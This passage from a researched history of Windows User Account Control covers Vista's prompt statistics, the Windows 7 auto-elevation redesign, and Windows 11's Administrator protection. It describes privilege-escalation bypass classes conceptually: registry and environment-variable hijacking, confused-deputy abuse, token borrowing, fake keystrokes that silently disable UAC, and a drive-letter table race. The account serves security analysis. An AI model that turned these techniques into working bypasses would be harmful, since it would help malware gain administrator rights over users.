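Fathi's October 2008 post contained the most detailed figures Microsoft had released about UAC. They came largely from customers who had agreed to send anonymous usage data. A "session" in these data runs from sign-in to sign-out, up to a maximum of 24 hours. Service Pack 1 was Vista's first major update.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% (first months of Vista) | 33% (Service Pack 1) |
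| Different programs and tasks that caused prompts | 775,312 (first months of Vista) | 168,149 (August 2008) |
| Windows components among the 50 most frequent sources of prompts | 17 (original Vista) | 29 (Service Pack 1) |
| Prompts that consumer administrators approved | 89% (original Vista) | 91% (Service Pack 1) |

Fathi warned that prompts also become rarer as a machine ages, because its owner installs less and changes fewer settings. Ageing alone could have produced the whole decline in the first row, although it probably didn't. To take invented numbers, suppose that new machines show a prompt in 60 percent of sessions and older machines in 30 percent, and that no developer changes a program. The overall figure would fall from 50 percent when two thirds of sessions take place on new machines to 33 percent when only a tenth do.

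The 78 percent fall in the number of prompting programs seems to be better evidence that developers had changed their software, but some of it must have come from people no longer running certain installers. The count treated an installer and the application it installs as separate programs. Most installers legitimately need administrator rights, so they keep prompting however well developers write them, and they leave the count only when people stop running them. On the other hand, Vista gained users over those months, which should have added programs to the count. Fathi didn't publish how many computers reported in each period, so nobody outside Microsoft could correct for either effect.

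A count of programs also gives an obscure tool the same weight as one that interrupts millions of people. David Cross, a Microsoft manager who had worked on UAC, said in April 2008 that ten applications had caused 80 percent of the prompts, according to Digital Trends' *Windows Vista UAC Meant To Annoy Users*. If that was typical, the hundreds of thousands of other programs together caused a fifth of the prompts, and most of them could have stopped prompting without many users noticing. This may be why the number of programs causing prompts fell by more than three quarters while the share of sessions with a prompt fell by only a third.

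Windows itself accounted for about 40 percent of all prompts. Its share of the 50 most frequent sources rose after Service Pack 1, even though Microsoft had removed some of its own prompts, because other companies' programs had dropped off the list faster. Microsoft also made people approve running a downloaded program twice, first in an Internet Explorer warning and then in the UAC prompt that immediately followed.

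The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users were paying attention to the prompts. Fathi was concerned that people were answering out of habit, and in a Microsoft lab study only 13 percent of participants could say specifically why a prompt had appeared. But even a careful user would approve nearly every prompt if nearly all of them came from programs the user wanted. Cross took the fact that users cancelled 7 percent of prompts as a sign that they weren't clicking yes automatically. That isn't much stronger evidence, since people also cancel after double-clicking the wrong icon. Judging attention from these rates would require knowing how many approved programs were harmful and how many cancelled ones were harmless, and Microsoft published neither figure.

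### Annoying users to move developers

Cross was blunter at the RSA security conference that April. "The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users. I'm serious", he said, according to CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008). Microsoft wanted people to stop working as administrators and software companies to stop requiring them to, and he thought changing the whole industry took "a heavy hammer". Johansson agreed that influencing developers was central to UAC, but denied that Microsoft had designed it to be annoying.

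In Cross's version, a program that requests administrator rights it doesn't need interrupts its users every time they open it. The users complain or buy something else, and the developer fixes the program to keep them. Users therefore lose time and attention first, because of a fault that only the developer can fix. A penalty changes behavior most reliably when it falls on whoever can act, and here it reached the developer only if enough users complained or bought other software.

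Users had few ways to pass their annoyance on to developers, and they couldn't rewrite a program or exempt it from prompting. Since the Vista beta, people had asked for a list of trusted programs that could elevate without a prompt. Russinovich explains that Microsoft refused because developers would then avoid fixing their code. An installer that a user had approved once could add its own program to the list. The reasoning is sound, but it meant that users kept getting prompts so that developers would stay under pressure. Someone who depended on an old program that its maker no longer updated was interrupted for as long as they used it, even though their annoyance couldn't lead to a fix.

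Users could also turn UAC off. The tester with Visual Basic 6 did that, so his annoyance put no pressure on the makers of the tool. Before Vista went on general sale, Jim Allchin, a senior Microsoft executive, had stressed that security features must not become so cumbersome that people switch them off, according to Microsoft's *Jim Allchin on Security Features vs Convenience*. Cross said that 88 percent of Vista users kept UAC on. That figure shows that users did not abandon UAC en masse, but it is weak evidence that they accepted it, since UAC was on by default and Fathi conceded that the setting was hard to find. The other 12 percent may not all have chosen to turn it off, because some retailers sold computers with UAC already disabled, as Johansson complained. Turning UAC off also disabled Internet Explorer's Protected Mode, so those users lost a protection that had never shown them an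 elevation prompt.

Microsoft was also one of the developers that needed to change. Russinovich conceded in 2009 that elevation prompts did not educate or encourage Microsoft to make Windows work better for standard users, and just forced people to click again. Johansson found a similar problem in Visual Studio 2005, Microsoft's main tool for writing Windows software. After its first service pack, the program displayed a message telling developers to run it as administrator, though only certain tasks required that. Bad publicity had more effect on Microsoft than the prompts did. Hiskey cited "bad press articles" when he announced the 2006 cuts, and Computerworld reported that users' hostility had forced Microsoft to make them.

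There is reasonable evidence that other companies improved their software. Excluding Windows components, the list of the 50 most frequent sources of prompts contained 33 programs in the original Vista and 21 under Service Pack 1. This drop is more informative than the fall from 775,312 because it concerns prompts that many people saw. It doesn't show that annoyance caused the improvement, however. Microsoft was shimming popular programs itself, which removes a prompt without any work by the developer. It also gave software companies testing tools and detailed instructions, and planned a traveling lab to help them find faults. Virtualization also made annoyance less of an incentive, since developers had no reason to change a badly written program that seemed to work.

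Vista's most important change was to start programs with standard rights by default, even for administrators. A developer who tried an application on Vista could therefore discover that it needlessly required administrator rights before any customer complained. Companies could also set Vista to refuse all elevation requests from standard users, so such applications didn't work for those users. This put more pressure on developers than a prompt that customers could click through.

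Russinovich said Microsoft added elevation as a convenience, which is nearly the reverse of Cross's explanation. If people had needed to switch accounts for every administrative task, most would have switched to the administrator account once and stayed there, and developers would have had no reason to change. Both men may have been describing the same thing, since a prompt is convenient compared with switching accounts and annoying compared with XP. But in Russinovich's explanation, the new default got developers to change, and prompts helped by making that default bearable. His explanation seems more likely, and it implies that each prompt Microsoft could safely remove would have strengthened the policy by giving people one less reason to turn UAC off.

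### Not a security boundary

On February 12, 2007, a week after Apple's advertisement first aired, Russinovich wrote in the Microsoft blog post *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries* that UAC elevation did not create a new security boundary. He said potential attacks on it were therefore not security bugs, however easy or far-reaching they were. His article that June repeated that elevations were "conveniences and not security boundaries".

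Malware could gain elevated rights because a protected administrator's elevated programs read the same personal settings as the ordinary ones. With only standard rights, it could register itself in those settings as an extension to the file-open dialog, and Windows would load it into the next elevated program that showed the dialog. A standard user who used an administrator's password was safer, because the elevated program read the administrator's settings instead. But the two accounts' programs still shared a desktop and some areas of memory, which a sophisticated attacker could exploit.

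Microsoft could have closed some of these gaps by making Vista less compatible or harder to use. Users expected their settings and extensions to work in elevated programs, and separating those programs from them would have prevented this. Requiring Ctrl+Alt+Delete, a key combination that other programs cannot intercept, before anyone typed an administrator's password would have defeated forged password prompts. Microsoft offered this as an option but left it off by default for ease of use. Russinovich later recalled that an early design goal of Vista had been an impermeable barrier between standard and elevated programs, which Microsoft dropped because of usability and compatibility.

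Microsoft's other publications gave customers little indication of this. Its guide for testers, *Getting Started with User Account Control in Windows Vista Beta 2*, said that Microsoft had developed UAC to help prevent malware from installing itself silently and infecting the whole computer. A Microsoft blog post, *Allchin on Vista*, discussed UAC among Vista's "core security features". Johansson noted that the *Windows Vista Security Guide* presented UAC as the primary technology in its chapter on defending against malware, without mentioning that UAC was not meant to stop malware. In *Top Security Features in Windows Vista*, Microsoft employees Smith and Gnichtel offered the new security features as a major reason to upgrade and put UAC first. Further down, they acknowledged that it was "not a true security boundary" and that attackers could defeat it by several well-known methods.

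In *Mark's Advice to Windows Vista users on Security & Access Elevation*, the blogger kurtsh (2007) gave an explanation for the mismatch after talking with Russinovich. He wrote that the Windows team had grouped virtualization, the protected administrator's two tokens, elevation and integrity levels under one name to show how much it had done against malware, and had then marketed the bundle heavily. This account is second-hand, but it fits the documents. It also helps explain why people expected so much of the prompt, which was the only part of the bundle most of them saw.

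The advertising was partly true. Most malware of the time was written to run with administrator rights, and Russinovich expected much of it to fail under Vista for that reason alone. Johansson argued that a security technology doesn't have to stop every attack, since separate user accounts don't keep malware out either and everyone agrees they are worth having. But ordinary buyers could reasonably assume that clicking Cancel in a dialog would keep a malicious program from gaining control. According to the report that Brown copied, even Rutkowska, an expert, was surprised to learn from Microsoft officials that they did not regard running without administrator rights by default as a security mechanism.

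Russinovich recommended that people who wanted a real boundary use a standard account for daily work and switch to a separate administrator account for administrative tasks. Microsoft had introduced elevation to avoid the inconvenience of switching accounts.

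## The Windows 7 redesign

By the time Microsoft was planning Windows 7, many users found the prompts inconvenient. In October 2008 Fathi promised fewer prompts, clearer wording and more control over when they appear. Windows 7 kept Vista's two access tokens, secure desktop and integrity levels. The biggest change was that many parts of Windows could, by default, gain administrator rights without a prompt.

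### Four settings

Vista had only two settings, a prompt for every elevation or no UAC at all. Windows 7 had a slider with four positions, and users could open it from a link on the prompt.

| Setting | Another company's program wants administrator rights | The user changes a Windows setting | Where the prompt appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always notify | Prompt | Prompt | Secure desktop |
| Notify only when programs try to make changes (default) | Prompt | Usually no prompt | Secure desktop |
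| The same, without dimming the desktop | Prompt | Usually no prompt | Ordinary desktop |
| Never notify | No prompt | No prompt | Nowhere |

"Always notify" worked the way Vista had. According to Microsoft's January 2009 update for testers, *User Account Control (UAC)*, the option without dimming was useful on computers whose video drivers were slow to switch to the secure desktop. It also removed a barrier to software that tries to fake the user's answer, which is a large loss of protection for a smoother display. "Never notify" turned off all of UAC, including virtualization, and gave full rights to every program an administrator started.

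Microsoft chose its default for the many people whose only account was an administrator account. Smith and Key (2009), in *Windows 7*, a review for the website AnandTech, understood Microsoft's reasoning to be that most people saw most of their prompts while setting up Windows, and would have little reason to turn UAC off without those early prompts. The softer default could only protect people who would otherwise have turned UAC off. If Cross was right that 88 percent of Vista users left it on, at most about one user in eight could benefit, but the softer default applied to everyone who didn't move the slider.

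Upgrading from Vista also discarded the old UAC setting, according to Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control*. Users who had left Vista's prompts on therefore got the new default, with fewer prompts, without choosing it, and those who had turned UAC off presumably had it turned back on. Microsoft's *User Account Control settings* lists the same four positions and the same default for Windows 10 and 11.

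### Tasks that stopped needing administrator rights

The safest way to remove a prompt is to remove the need for administrator rights, because malware then has no extra rights to take over. Vista had already let standard users change the time zone, and Windows 7 went further. Standard users could now refresh the network address, pair a Bluetooth device, change the text size, and view but not change the firewall settings. They could also install optional updates and drivers from Windows Update. Microsoft controls that source, so malware that triggers such an installation can't easily supply its own driver.

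Microsoft also merged prompts that used to appear one after another, so users needed fewer clicks to copy files into a protected folder, run a downloaded installer or add an ActiveX control (an extension for Internet Explorer).

Estimates of the total effect differ widely. Paul Cook, a Microsoft director who worked on Windows 7 security, said the company had reduced 16 points of prompting and expected 29 percent fewer prompts than in Vista, according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*. The 29 percent figure is plausible, since Windows itself had caused about 40 percent of Vista's prompts. If other programs prompted as often as before, Microsoft would have had to remove nearly three quarters of Windows' own prompts.

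Digital Citizen's *Windows 7 vs. Windows Vista*, an informal test by a consumer website, found a reduction of about 67 percent. The site counted kinds of task, which it chose itself, so a rarely used control panel counted as much as an installer that people run every week. Cook estimated how many prompts people would see, so his lower figure is probably closer to most users' experience, even though it came from Microsoft.

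Microsoft's *What's New in User Account Control* lists installing or removing software among the tasks that cause no prompts at the default setting. At least for installing, this contradicts Russinovich and Microsoft's current support page, which say the default still prompts when a non-Microsoft program requests administrator rights.

### Elevation without a prompt

Many administrative tasks still needed administrator rights, so Microsoft introduced auto-elevation, which gives chosen Windows components those rights without a prompt. It works in the two middle positions of the slider and only for protected administrators. Standard users still have to enter an administrator's password.

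For an ordinary program file, Russinovich gives three conditions:

- It carries a digital signature made with the certificate that Microsoft reserves for code included in Windows. Microsoft's other products don't qualify.
- It is in one of a few folders that standard users can't modify, such as System32, where Windows keeps most of its own programs.
- Its manifest contains the property "autoElevate", which marks it as eligible.

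The signature shows who made the file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't cover the libraries that the program loads after it starts, and a program often looks for those in its own folder. If a genuine Windows program could elevate itself from the Downloads folder, malware could put a harmful library beside it and wait for Windows to load it with administrator rights. The folder rule is meant to prevent this. The manifest lets Microsoft choose which programs can skip the prompt, so it can keep the prompt for Windows tools with dangerous abilities.

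A few programs are eligible through a list built into Windows instead of their manifests. They include the wizard that moves a user's files to a new computer and the service pack installer. Microsoft also supplied these programs for older versions of Windows, where the new property would have caused an error.

The Microsoft Management Console, which Hiskey had refused to exempt from prompts in 2006, needed a stricter check. When someone starts the console in Windows 7, Windows also examines the file that specifies which tools to load. That file has to meet the same signature and folder conditions and be on an internal list, which includes nearly all the console files that come with Windows.

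Windows can also auto-elevate just part of a task. When a protected administrator creates a folder inside Program Files, Explorer, the file manager, keeps its standard rights and passes the work to a component that Windows elevates. The component and the program that calls it must both belong to Windows, but the calling program doesn't need to be eligible for auto-elevation.

Microsoft still required a prompt before some of its own programs could elevate. The command prompt can run any script that another program gives it, and Rundll32 can run code from any library. If these had elevated silently, developers could have used them to get administrator rights without asking the user. One tester found that the registry editor also prompted, and another pointed out that without a prompt, people could use it to import harmful settings from a file.

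Russinovich says that Microsoft chose the programs eligible for auto-elevation by asking whether a developer could "inadvertently or trivially" come to depend on administrator rights through them. That test works for honest developers, who would rather fix their programs than insert code into Explorer to use its privileges, but malware writers are willing to insert the code. Russinovich conceded that malware could use auto-elevation to gain administrator rights, but he considered the new default no less secure than Vista's behavior, because malware could also exploit an elevation that the user had approved. He understates the difference, because under "Always notify" the malware still needs somebody to click Yes.

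### Why users could not exempt their own programs

Microsoft exempted many of its own programs from prompts but did not let users exempt programs of their own choosing. One tester asked for a checkbox reading "Don't prompt UAC for This Program Again", which would have given the chosen program standing permission. Russinovich understood why people were aggravated by having to approve the same program every day, and accepted that some programs might legitimately need administrator rights.

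Microsoft refused for the same reason as with Vista: installers could add their own programs to the list, and developers would stop fixing their code. Allowing only administrators to edit the list would not have helped, because most installers run with administrator rights. Requiring a separate confirmation for each entry would not have helped either, because a program with full administrator rights can usually change the list wherever Windows stores it.

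Auto-elevation made this policy uneven. Users still complained to other companies' developers about prompts, but Microsoft no longer received such complaints about many of its own components that required administrator rights.

Some of Microsoft's readers wanted a button to run a program without elevation even when it requested administrator rights. Without one, they had to edit the program's manifest, apply a compatibility shim or run the program in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. Another reader warned that many programs would crash with a confusing error. Such crashes would have been a nuisance but not a security problem, because the button would have granted no extra rights. The button would also have partly addressed Rutkowska's complaint about the Tetris installer, since users could have tried running it with standard rights.

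### Testing the softer default

Microsoft tested the new default with users before the public beta. DeVaan's *Update on UAC*, a February 2009 post on Microsoft's Windows 7 blog, described two groups of "regular people" who used an early build named M3. Half had the slider at "Always notify" and half had the new default. A session ran from switching the computer on to switching it off, up to one day.

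People who saw more than two prompts in a session felt that the prompts were irritating and got in the way of their work. Sessions with more than two prompts made up 15 percent of sessions (1 in 6.7) with "Always notify" and 4 percent (1 in 24) with the new default. For someone with one session a day, that is about once a week with "Always notify" and once every three and a half weeks with the new default.

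Microsoft also compared how many people in each group had malware cleaned up by Windows Defender, its built-in malware scanner. DeVaan reported "no meaningful difference".

He published no sample size, test period or infection counts, and did not explain how Microsoft had assigned people to the groups. The missing numbers matter because infections are rare. Suppose each group had 500 people and 2 percent of them would normally get malware during the test. Microsoft would expect 10 infections per group. A setting that raised infections by half would lead to about 15, but the test could miss this effect because a difference that small could easily be chance.

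The measure would have been flawed even with a larger sample. Defender detects only malware that it recognizes. More importantly, the two settings should differ in how often malware gains administrator rights once it is on a computer, but the count measured only how many people got malware. The testers also used an early build, before attackers had much reason to write malware that exploited auto-elevation.

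DeVaan's figures are decent evidence that the new default interrupted people less, but poor evidence that it was as safe as the old one. They also come from Microsoft, which wanted to ship the new default. DeVaan said the company would keep collecting data during the beta to see whether the results held in a much broader study.

DeVaan also gave an argument for the new default that didn't depend on the malware count. Microsoft's telemetry, surveys and usability tests had shown that the information in a prompt helps people much less as prompts become more frequent. If so, removing routine prompts could make the remaining ones more useful. But DeVaan gave no figures for this effect, and the limit of two prompts per session measures irritation, which doesn't show whether people read the prompts.

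### A dialog that people could explain

Microsoft also redesigned the dialog, replacing Vista's Continue and Cancel options with Yes and No. When it tested new design concepts in its own lab, 83 percent of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt, compared with 13 percent in the earlier study of Vista's prompts. Some people in the Vista study did not remember seeing a dialog. Fathi quoted participants who liked that the new dialogs were "simple", highlighted verified publishers, showed where the file came from and included "a meaningful question".

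The difference is so large that better wording and layout very probably helped. But Fathi did not publish the number of participants or say whether both groups did the same tasks, and the 83 percent refers to concepts that were still in development in 2008. Even someone who can correctly explain that a prompt appeared because an installer was trying to change the computer may not know whether the installer is safe.

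A lab session also can't show how people treat a dialog after months of use. Participants have a reason to look at a design they have never seen, so some of the improvement may have been due to novelty. The new default reduced this problem by making prompts rarer. The two changes supported each other, because a prompt only helps users who both read it and understand it.

### Turning off the prompts without a prompt

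In the beta, the default setting was supposed to notify users when programs tried to change the computer, but not when users changed Windows settings themselves. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, pointed out that the two are hard to tell apart because a user always acts through software. Hiskey had said in 2006 that Windows could not tell them apart, and Windows 7 still couldn't. It relied on the program's certificate, so it treated any change made through one of its own control panels as the user's, even if another program was sending the keystrokes.

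The UAC slider was one of those control panels. In late January 2009 the bloggers Long Zheng and Rafael Rivera published code that turned UAC off without a prompt by sending fake keystrokes to Windows. According to The Register's *Windows 7 UAC shutoff 'bug' leaves Microsoft unmoved* (2009), Zheng warned that malware could then restart the computer and run with full administrator rights from the user's startup folder. The user might still believe that UAC was active.

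Another tester had tried sending fake keystrokes to the Microsoft Management Console, but they did not seem to work. The console ran elevated, so its integrity level would have protected it from programs with standard rights. The slider evidently lacked this protection in the beta. As a simple fix, Zheng proposed showing a prompt on the secure desktop whenever anyone changed the UAC setting.

Microsoft first replied that the behavior was "by design". In Computerworld's *Microsoft denies Windows 7 UAC vulnerability*, a company spokesman said the default was meant to let people change Windows settings, including the UAC level, without prompts. Roger (2009), a Microsoft employee, made the same case more impatiently in his blog post *The Windows 7 UAC "Vulnerability"*. He wrote that users had asked for fewer prompts when changing settings, that Microsoft had done as they asked, and that UAC was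 one of the settings.

DeVaan gave the fullest defense. He argued that a flaw was a vulnerability only if it let malware onto the computer without consent, and that Zheng's code had to be running there already to work. He added that prompts had a limited effect on malware that was already running, because clever malware avoids operations that need elevation.

Most of the readers who replied to him accepted the new default but wanted one exception, a prompt when the UAC setting itself was changed. This would have added almost no inconvenience, since people rarely change the setting and one more prompt would hardly take them past two in a session. One reader asked why permanent access should be easier to get than temporary access. A program needed the user's approval to get administrator rights once, but it could get them permanently by turning off the prompts. Another reader defended Microsoft,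 arguing that a malicious installer the user has approved already has administrator rights and doesn't need to disable UAC. That is true of installers, but Zheng's code started with only standard rights.

DeVaan's argument also went too far. If what malware does after it starts running doesn't count, then a prompt that restrains running programs has no security value at any setting.

Microsoft gave way late on February 5, about a week after the first reports. In Microsoft's *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up*, DeVaan and his colleague Steven Sinofsky announced two changes. The UAC control panel would run at the high integrity level, which blocks fake keystrokes from ordinary programs, and changing the UAC setting would require confirmation. They compared the setting to a password, which people can change only by entering the old one. Prince (2009) reports in *Microsoft Agrees to Additional Windows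 7 UAC Change to Address Concerns* that the company had agreed a few hours earlier to fix another flaw that Zheng and Rivera had found.

Microsoft said it had already planned to raise the panel's integrity level. *Microsoft backtracks on Windows 7 UAC* (Thurrott, 2009) mocked this as a refusal to admit that the critics had any influence. That was unfair, because Microsoft credited the second change directly to their feedback. Its claim to have already planned the first change is also believable, because Windows could have elevated the panel silently. This would have stopped the fake keystrokes and still spared users a prompt, as the spokesman said Microsoft intended. An employee likewise wrote in Microsoft's *Windows 7 and UAC* that the company had apparently planned the change before the beta and then postponed it to the release candidate, the nearly final test version.

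When Smith and Key reviewed that version in May 2009, Microsoft had removed the UAC panel from the list of programs that elevate without a prompt, and the published attack no longer worked. They still thought keeping Vista's stricter behavior might have been better, because an attacker might break out of another auto-elevating program and disable UAC from there.

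## UAC bypasses and the Windows 11 replacement

Smith and Key were right to worry about Windows 7. Microsoft had protected the UAC slider, but attackers found many other trusted parts of Windows that could give a program administrator rights without a prompt. In October 2025 Microsoft shipped a replacement, Administrator protection, which removes most of what made these bypasses possible but was still off by default a year later.

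### One account on both sides of the prompt

A protected administrator's elevated programs run under the same account as their unelevated ones, so Windows can't keep the two apart by comparing accounts. Integrity levels separate them only partially.

James Forshaw of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, described the consequences in January 2026. Windows lets a program temporarily borrow another process's token and act with its rights, which is useful for services that work for many users. Before allowing this, Windows checked the user and the integrity level, but it did not originally check whether the token was elevated. Because both programs ran as the same user, malware with standard rights could sometimes borrow an elevated program's token.

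The prompt does not stop this. *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), a post from MORSE, a Microsoft team that reviews the security of Windows features, explains that Windows prompts before it creates an elevated token, not when a program uses one. The sudo developers had a related problem when a new login session could use an old time stamp, and they responded by recording more about who had authenticated to create it.

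### Settings and files that both sides read

Under UAC, elevated programs read the same personal files and settings as ordinary programs. In Russinovich's example, this is how a malicious file-dialog extension gets administrator rights.

Other bypasses redirected an elevated program's lookups. One Windows tool checked the registry for the program to start next, and it looked at the user's personal settings before the system-wide ones. The personal entry normally didn't exist, but any program with standard rights could create it and name a program of its own. Because Windows elevated the tool automatically, the substitute program got administrator rights without the user seeing a prompt.

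Windows also runs some maintenance tasks with administrator rights. At least one of them found its program through an environment variable that the user could override, and an ordinary program could start the task at any time. sudo discards most of the user's environment variables to prevent this kind of interference.

In both cases, the mistake was to let a program with administrator rights depend on settings that any of the user's programs could change. File permissions worked correctly, since users are supposed to be able to change their own settings.

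### Confused deputies

A confused deputy is a program that has more rights than its caller and can be made to use them on the caller's behalf. The attacker doesn't have to break into the program, because it performs its normal function at the attacker's request.

Auto-elevation gave Windows many potential confused deputies, including the component that changes protected folders for Explorer. Explorer runs with standard rights, and malware running under the same account can insert code into it. The component then receives the malware's request from a genuine Windows program and carries it out with administrator rights. The malware could use this to place a harmful library in a protected folder for an elevated program to load later. spoofy calls attacks through this component the most prevalent of those that auto-elevation made possible.

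Microsoft's conditions for auto-elevation, such as the signature and the folder, can show that a component is genuine but not who initiated the request. Stricter signature checks wouldn't have helped, since nobody had forged or altered the component. Hiskey had raised the same problem in 2006. Vista dealt with it by asking the user each time, but in Windows 7 Microsoft stopped doing this for its own components.

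### 81 techniques

In January 2026, Forshaw counted 81 techniques in a public collection of UAC bypasses. Microsoft had fixed some of them in major updates, but others still worked silently on the latest version of Windows 11. Microsoft never officially acknowledges fixing a UAC bypass, so a company that wants to know which ones still work on its computers has to test them or rely on someone who has.

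The number counts the ways people have found around the prompt, but it is a poor measure of how often anyone uses them. Some techniques are variants of others, and malware needs only one that works on the computer it has reached. Attackers can also take techniques from a public collection instead of finding their own. Forshaw says malware regularly uses known bypasses.

Microsoft does not issue security updates for UAC bypasses by default, which helps explain why the list of them grew so long. When the security company Fortra reported a related way for an attacker to gain administrator privileges, through a fake system library, Microsoft refused to accept it as a vulnerability and cited its list of features that it does not consider security boundaries, according to Dark Reading.

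The policy also discourages people from reporting bypasses. Forshaw had known for years about an odd behavior in Windows that might have allowed a bypass. He couldn't find a practical way to exploit it, and because UAC wasn't a security boundary, he saw no point in reporting it. Other researchers have presumably made the same choice, so there are probably more bypasses than the 81 published techniques.

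### Did auto-elevation make Windows less secure?

Russinovich and Forshaw disagree about this. The 2009 claim by Russinovich that the Windows 7 default was no less secure than Vista's behavior rests on how easily malware could hijack an elevation that does show a prompt:

- It can wait for the user to start an unsigned installer and swap in a malicious file with the same name, which makes the prompt look the same.
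- It can replace the libraries that a genuine program loads from a folder under the user's control.
- It can copy a genuine program to a folder whose name differs from the real one by a missing space, and control the libraries there.

Malware doesn't have to wait for an elevation. Russinovich wrote that it could trigger one that would fool even the most security-conscious users, and he had publicly demonstrated such a hijacking. In the Vista era, a researcher named Whitehouse also warned that attackers could subvert the dialog's colors and that users trusted those colors, according to eWEEK's *Microsoft*. The argument is that malware gains little from being able to skip the prompt if users can't tell a hijacked elevation from a normal one.

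Forshaw argues that getting administrator rights silently was harder on Vista, because most routes still showed a prompt, and that auto-elevation made it easier by letting attackers repurpose Windows' own programs. His claim rests on his knowledge of the mechanism, the techniques researchers and attackers have published since, and his own experience finding bypasses. Microsoft's reviewers came to agree. spoofy wrote that auto-elevation had opened "a huge hole in the Windows security model", despite the restrictions on which programs could use it.

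Russinovich asked whether malware designed for the purpose could eventually get administrator rights, and it could at either setting. Forshaw asked whether it could do so without anyone seeing a prompt, which was much easier at the new default. Forshaw's question matters because hijacking a prompt only works if somebody is at the computer and agrees, and on a computer that is already set up, the next suitable elevation may be days away. An unexpected prompt may also make the user suspicious. A silent bypass can work within seconds on an unattended computer, and the attacker can try another if the first one fails.

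The two settings would be equally secure if the user's chance to refuse made no difference. Russinovich's examples show only that a prompt is an unreliable barrier against well-designed malware. He was also writing about the release candidate, before attackers had years to work on the finished product. The advice from MITRE, an organization that catalogs attack techniques, fits Forshaw's view better. Its *User Account Control* recommends the highest UAC setting where possible, even though bypasses exist.

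Neither argument rests on counts of infected computers, but Forshaw's is the stronger one about the design.

### A hidden account for elevated programs

Compatibility had kept Microsoft from making UAC a security boundary. Softpedia's *Microsoft Top Vista Mitigations Are Not Security Features* reported that the company also argued that the drawbacks of some boundaries outweighed their benefits to users.

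Windows already had a sounder form of elevation, in which a standard user's elevated programs run under a separate administrator's account. This keeps the two accounts' settings apart and prevents ordinary programs from borrowing the elevated token, because the token belongs to another user. But somebody has to know the administrator's password, and sharing it with everyone who occasionally installs a program would be a serious risk. Forshaw considers this form of elevation useful mainly for technical support.

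Administrator protection gives administrators a similar separation without a password to share. Forshaw regards it as a third UAC mechanism because it uses much of the same code.

| | Administrator with UAC | Standard user with UAC | Administrator protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated programs run under | The user's own account | Another administrator's account | A hidden account linked to the user |
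| They share the user's personal files and settings | Yes | No | No |
| Windows components elevate silently | Many, by default | No | No, with a narrow exception |
| The person provides | A click | An administrator's password | Their own PIN, face or fingerprint, or a click if the administrator allows it |

Windows creates the hidden account when the user first elevates a program. The account belongs to the Administrators group but has no password, and only certain system processes can log on with it. Windows checks that the requesting process has system rights and compares its location with a built-in list. spoofy admits that the location check wouldn't be a boundary by itself. It is meant to stop other system components, such as the sign-in screen or remote desktop, from accidentally exposing the account.

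The hidden account also has its own profile, with separate personal files and settings. Malware can still change the user's settings, but elevated programs no longer read them. Microsoft had avoided this separation in Vista, and users now notice it. According to Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025), a file saved from an elevated program goes by default into the hidden account's Documents folder, where the user may not find it. Someone who switches Notepad to a dark theme has to do it again in the elevated Notepad.

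Developers have more trouble because extensions they install in Visual Studio for their own account aren't available when they run it elevated. Microsoft says many tasks still work, but it doesn't support running Visual Studio elevated with Administrator protection on.

Removing auto-elevation eliminates a class of deputies. spoofy counts 23 programs and about 92 components that no longer elevate silently. The exception is for startup entries that only an administrator can change, so malware with standard rights can't use it to elevate itself. Users will see more prompts, though spoofy expects far fewer than in Vista because Microsoft has removed many unnecessary elevations since then. The post gives no prompt counts, which would be useful because extra prompts for routine Windows tasks could make people pay less attention to other prompts.

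Windows Hello, which signs users in with a PIN, face or fingerprint, verifies more reliably who is answering the prompt. A child at an unlocked computer can't supply a parent's fingerprint, and neither can malware that sends fake clicks. Companies that find this too slow can choose a simple confirmation instead. Neither version gives the user more information about what the program will do.

Windows creates the elevated token only after the user approves and destroys it when the process ends, so the next task needs a new approval. This resembles sudo with a timeout of zero, except that an elevated program keeps its rights until it closes, as a root shell does. The short lifetime helps against malware that arrives between administrative tasks, when there is no elevated token to steal.

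The user still has to approve full administrator rights for a whole program. spoofy lists more granular use of elevated rights as an aim of Administrator protection, but this largely means asking developers to elevate only the part of a program that needs it. Forshaw would have preferred a bolder design, such as a proper version of sudo or something like Linux capabilities, which would give a user specific extra rights for certain tasks.

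### Nine bypasses before release

Microsoft's reviewers tested Administrator protection against 79 known UAC bypasses and reported in January 2025 that it fully or partially mitigated all but one. They didn't say how many of the 78 were only partially mitigated. Testing known bypasses also can't find flaws introduced by the new design.

Microsoft asked Forshaw to look for bypasses, and he assumed this was partly because of his record with complicated UAC bypasses. It gave him a design document and said it would fix whatever he found. He counted three things as a bypass: changing the hidden account's files or settings, taking over one of its running programs, and starting a program with administrator rights without a prompt. He found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently.

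Some of the bypasses were old UAC problems with publicly available test code. One involved the maintenance task with the environment variable. spoofy had written that separate profiles prevented such attacks, but Google Project Zero's second post on the subject, from February 2026, says the task was still vulnerable in the version Forshaw tested. He concluded that more rigorous testing during development would have caught many of the old bypasses.

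Another came from a behavior he had known about for years. Each login session has its own table of drive letters, which Windows creates the first time a program in that session needs it. Under UAC, all of a user's elevated programs shared one session. By the time malware could run, some elevated program had nearly always opened a file, so the table already existed and ordinary programs couldn't change it.

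Administrator protection starts a new session for each elevation, and the table now didn't exist for a brief moment each time. A program with standard rights could cause Windows to create the table early and become its owner. It could then send the elevated program to the wrong files. Windows would normally have created the table in time, but a separate security measure, which Microsoft had added to prevent a similar attack, stopped it from doing so.

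Forshaw traced the flaw to five separate behaviors of Windows and didn't blame Microsoft for missing it. Short-lived tokens mostly make elevation safer, as intended, but here they turned a harmless oddity into a vulnerability. Microsoft fixed the flaw before release by preventing ordinary programs from creating the table in this way.

### Screen readers and the prompt

Five of the nine bypasses stemmed from accessibility support. Someone who uses a screen reader or an on-screen keyboard needs it to work in every window, including those of elevated programs. Integrity levels would normally prevent this, so Vista introduced a permission that lets accessibility programs control such windows.

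Windows can't reasonably show a prompt before it grants this permission, because a person may need the accessibility program to answer it. Windows checks that the program declares that it needs the permission, has a valid signature and is stored in a folder that ordinary users can't change. The signature can use any certificate that the computer trusts, and Forshaw notes that getting one is easier than it sounds.

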